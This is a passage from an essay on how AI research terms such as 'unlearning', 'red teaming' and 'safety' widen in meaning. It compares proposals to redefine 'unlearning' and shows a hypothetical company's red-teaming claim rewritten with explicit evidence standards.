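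They list several rewards for using an evocative term. Such a term makes a paper look novel to a conference, sets a product apart from its competitors, and gives journalists a story and investors a reason to expect growth. Headlines then make the term seem normal, and researchers and companies pick it up again.

This is a possible cause, and the evidence for it is mainly examples. To show that rewards make a word spread, somebody would have to compare evocative and plain names for similar techniques and find that the evocative ones caught on more often. LaCroix and colleagues cite research by Tully and colleagues suggesting that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. That gives companies a motive to make their products seem mysterious, but it doesn't show that they chose their vocabulary for that reason.

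LaCroix and colleagues give the history of "hallucination" in a footnote, and it only partly fits their account. In 1982, text-processing researchers were already using the word for a system's complete misreadings of a text. Image-processing researchers later used it for invented detail that could be useful. Computer scientists had therefore borrowed the word more than once, long before chatbots made it famous. The early borrowing seems fairly innocent, although rewards may help explain why the word has lasted.

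Deliberate ambiguity is harder still to establish, because it depends on intent. McCarthy's case comes closest, but someone can choose an attractive name without wanting people to misunderstand it. Nobody appears to have published evidence that anyone intended "unlearning", "robustness", "red teaming" or "interpretability" to be misunderstood. Setting intent aside is fairer to individual researchers, but we still lack the comparison between evocative and plain names.

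### How "safety" widened

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) study "safe", the broadest word in the field. They borrow the term *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It spread horizontally to adults at work and people online, and vertically to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

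For "safety", they start from a common engineering definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that "AI safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and to *existential risk*, the risk that future AI systems cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It has also spread vertically to effects on mood and general mental wellbeing, where engineers had mostly counted injury, death and severe psychological damage.

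The same two directions describe the narrower terms quite well. "Unlearning" spread horizontally, from training examples to behaviours, and "mechanistic interpretability" spread vertically, from reverse-engineering a whole network to using any information from inside it.

Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the widening of "safety" is progress. They say its benefits include encouraging people to consider more of the ways a system can do harm. They also hope it will improve *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, because developers will have to specify which harms they mean. The record of "unlearning" is discouraging, because its meaning widened too and many authors still didn't specify which guarantee they meant.

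The costs they describe include disputes about the field's purpose. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help people who had lost their jobs.

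Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep directly to technological advances, because AI systems can cause harms that older machines couldn't. This is plausible for wellbeing, since a chatbot can form a kind of relationship with a lonely user. It is less clear for existential risk, where the harm lies in the future and the concern rests partly on argument.

Their method also can't isolate the cause. The narrow definition comes from safety engineers, while the broad ones come from governments, research institutes and AI researchers. The contrast therefore mixes a change over time with a difference between communities, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their account covers both. A better study would track how one community used the word year by year and check whether new senses followed new products, funding or people.

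Both papers are good evidence that AI terms have several senses. Both also propose causes, and neither tests them against the alternatives.

### What broad words are good for

People can work together without agreeing on what their shared words mean. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) shows how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, founded in 1908. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live, while amateur collectors enjoyed camping and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige.

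Star and Griesemer call the things that held this collaboration together *boundary objects*. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. It is loosely structured when groups share it and tightly structured when a single group works with it. The state of California was one. The collectors saw a landscape to preserve, the university saw the public it served, and Grinnell saw an outdoor laboratory with a convenient border.

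The broad term "red teaming" can also let security engineers, social scientists and volunteers join an exercise before they agree on what counts as a failure. Even Feffer and colleagues, who criticise how companies use the term, grant that it may be "a valuable big-tent idea". The shared word "unlearning" may have encouraged researchers to try deletion methods on poisoned data, where they learned a good deal about the methods' limits.

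Defenders of broad terms could easily forget the other half of Star and Griesemer's explanation, which is that Grinnell standardised the methods. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a fixed format. One zoologist said that a specimen without a label "is just dead meat". Alexander once complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls. Grinnell insisted that collectors and trappers prepare and describe their specimens in a set way, but he didn't ask them to learn evolutionary theory.

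In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, written about two decades later, Star observed that people who used the concept had concentrated on its flexibility of meaning. They had paid less attention to the practical arrangements around the objects and to how groups move back and forth between loose and tight versions, so the term itself had become too flexible.

One museum can show that cooperation without consensus is possible, but not that a vague word works better than a clear one. The case does suggest that if "unlearning" stays broad, every result should come with the equivalent of a specimen label, stating the comparison, the conditions and the evidence.

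### Two proposals that swap a word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for data deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues want to call data deletion "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for behaviour removal. Take the earlier example of a model trained on 1,000 scam emails, of which the developer has found 100.

| What the developer achieves | Name under Yoon and colleagues' proposal | Name under Triantafillou and colleagues' proposal |
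|---|---|---|
| The model matches one retrained without the 100 known emails | Unlearning | Untraining |
| The model matches one retrained without all 1,000 | Not unlearning, unless the forget set lists all 1,000 | Unlearning |
| The model is unchanged, but a filter blocks scam emails | Inference-time intervention | Neither |

If both proposals caught on, readers could be worse off than now. "This method achieves unlearning but not untraining" would make sense to readers who follow one proposal and confuse those who follow the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues as having a similar motivation but a different perspective, without mentioning that the two papers give the word incompatible meanings.

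LaCroix and colleagues recall the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's advice that a technical version of an everyday concept should be similar to the original, exact, fruitful and simple. These criteria help in comparing the proposals. Yoon and colleagues' version is more exact and keeps the meaning that Cao and Yang gave the word in 2015. Triantafillou and colleagues' version fits the ordinary difference between training on examples and learning from them. It also raises useful research questions, such as what share of the bad examples a developer has to find before a method can remove the rest of the behaviour.

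Yoon and colleagues have the better claim to the word, mainly because their definition is complete, while Triantafillou and colleagues' is still a sketch. But the goal Triantafillou and colleagues have identified needs a name, because Yoon and colleagues' list of other uses, from suppression to filters, has no obvious place for a model that really matches one that never saw the behaviour.

A milder fix is to keep "unlearning" as the broad term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier has its own standard of evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues reject it because "data unlearning" could describe either the algorithm's input or its result. They point out that a developer always gives the algorithm some data, but the result may be no change, the loss of a few examples or the loss of a whole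 concept. This objection is fair, but it applies more to those two qualifiers than to qualifiers in general.

### One claim, rewritten

A hypothetical company announces, "Our chatbot has unlearned scam emails, and it passed red teaming." The company had altered the model to remove the influence of 100 known scam emails and added a filter to block scams. It tested the alteration on a smaller model. Ten contractors then sent the finished product 300 different requests for scam emails, trying each request once, and six got through.

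| Repair | The claim, rewritten | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlearning" means data deletion | "The model has unlearned 100 scam emails, and a filter blocks new ones." | Deletion and blocking are now separate claims |
| "Unlearning" means behaviour removal | "We untrained the model on 100 scam emails, but it hasn't unlearned how to write them." | A warning that the skill may remain |
| Qualifiers | "We used data unlearning for 100 emails and output suppression for scams in general." | The kind of each claim, but no evidence |
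| Stated reference model | "A smaller model, altered the same way, answered almost exactly like one retrained without the 100 emails." | The comparison, and the fact that it used a stand-in |
| Question bank | "Ten contractors tested the product with its filter on. We had decided beforehand to accept a failure rate of up to 3%." | Who tested what, and the company's own limit |
| Defined estimand | "We estimate a 2% chance that a request of the kinds listed here gets a usable scam email on the first try." | A quantity that somebody else can check |

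The first three versions help only readers who know which convention the company follows. Someone used to Triantafillou and colleagues' vocabulary would take "has unlearned 100 scam emails" to mean that the model had lost the skill behind them. The last three versions are clear even to readers who have never heard of the dispute, and together they reveal a problem that the announcement hid. With six successes in 300 tries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%, even if the company judged every response correctly, so the company can't be confident that it met its own 3% limit.

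Each of these repairs also requires more than would fit in one sentence. Yoon and colleagues want papers to compare the altered model's other abilities with the reference model's as well, and to check whether the altered model picks up the deleted material more easily than the reference model does when both are trained a little further.

Feffer and colleagues propose a question bank that covers the testers as well as the system. It includes questions about what incentives the testers have, whether their resources resemble a real adversary's, and whether somebody else could repeat the exercise. Another question is whether the exercise is meant to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for many, or assess the risk of a particular one. The company in the example would have to admit that its contractors tried each request only once, while few scammers would stop after one try.

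An estimand can be precisely defined and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that definition, but it has nothing to do with safety. Their framework separates a *background concept* such as safety, which people may understand in conflicting ways, from the precise version researchers choose for a particular measurement. Critics can then dispute whether the precise version captures what matters, and separately whether the test measured it accurately. Researchers can keep using the broad word as long as nobody treats it as what the test measured.

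### Which repairs have spread

There is little sign so far that anyone has adopted the new vocabulary. Both proposals for "unlearning" date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will spread. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* already sorts benchmarks by whether they concern given examples or a whole behaviour, so the distinction may catch on even if the word "untraining" doesn't. Older campaigns for plainer words are not encouraging. In the 1970s, McDermott asked AI researchers to stop using wishful names, and LaCroix and colleagues were still asking half a century later.

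Researchers do use retrained references, but TOFU and MUSE had them before Yoon and colleagues called for them. Feffer and colleagues left it to future research to improve and evaluate their question bank. Like the bank, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for companies to decide in advance which risks they would accept, but its drafters may not have taken the idea from the bank.

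The clearest success comes from research on adversarial images, where testing a defence with attacks designed for it went from rare to standard between 2017 and 2020. Researchers can evidently change what evidence they expect from each other within a few years. But the meaning of "adaptive attack", the name for this better test, soon began to drift too, so a standard of evidence still needs checking after it has a name.

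Stating the guarantee therefore seems to matter more than choosing the word. Triantafillou and colleagues partly disagree. They think it isn't enough for each paper to explain its own problem, because shared definitions would help researchers find the right methods and compare results. But they also call on authors to state precisely which problem they address, which authors can do before the field agrees on definitions.

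The choice of word still matters when readers see the term without the guarantee. Many people read only a paper's title, and a customer may see only the announcement. LaCroix and colleagues argue that a footnote or scare quotes don't excuse a term that will predictably mislead the public. "Unlearning" in a press release is probably such a term. "Data deletion" and "output suppression" are duller, but they describe the result, and neither side in the dispute has given them a second meaning.
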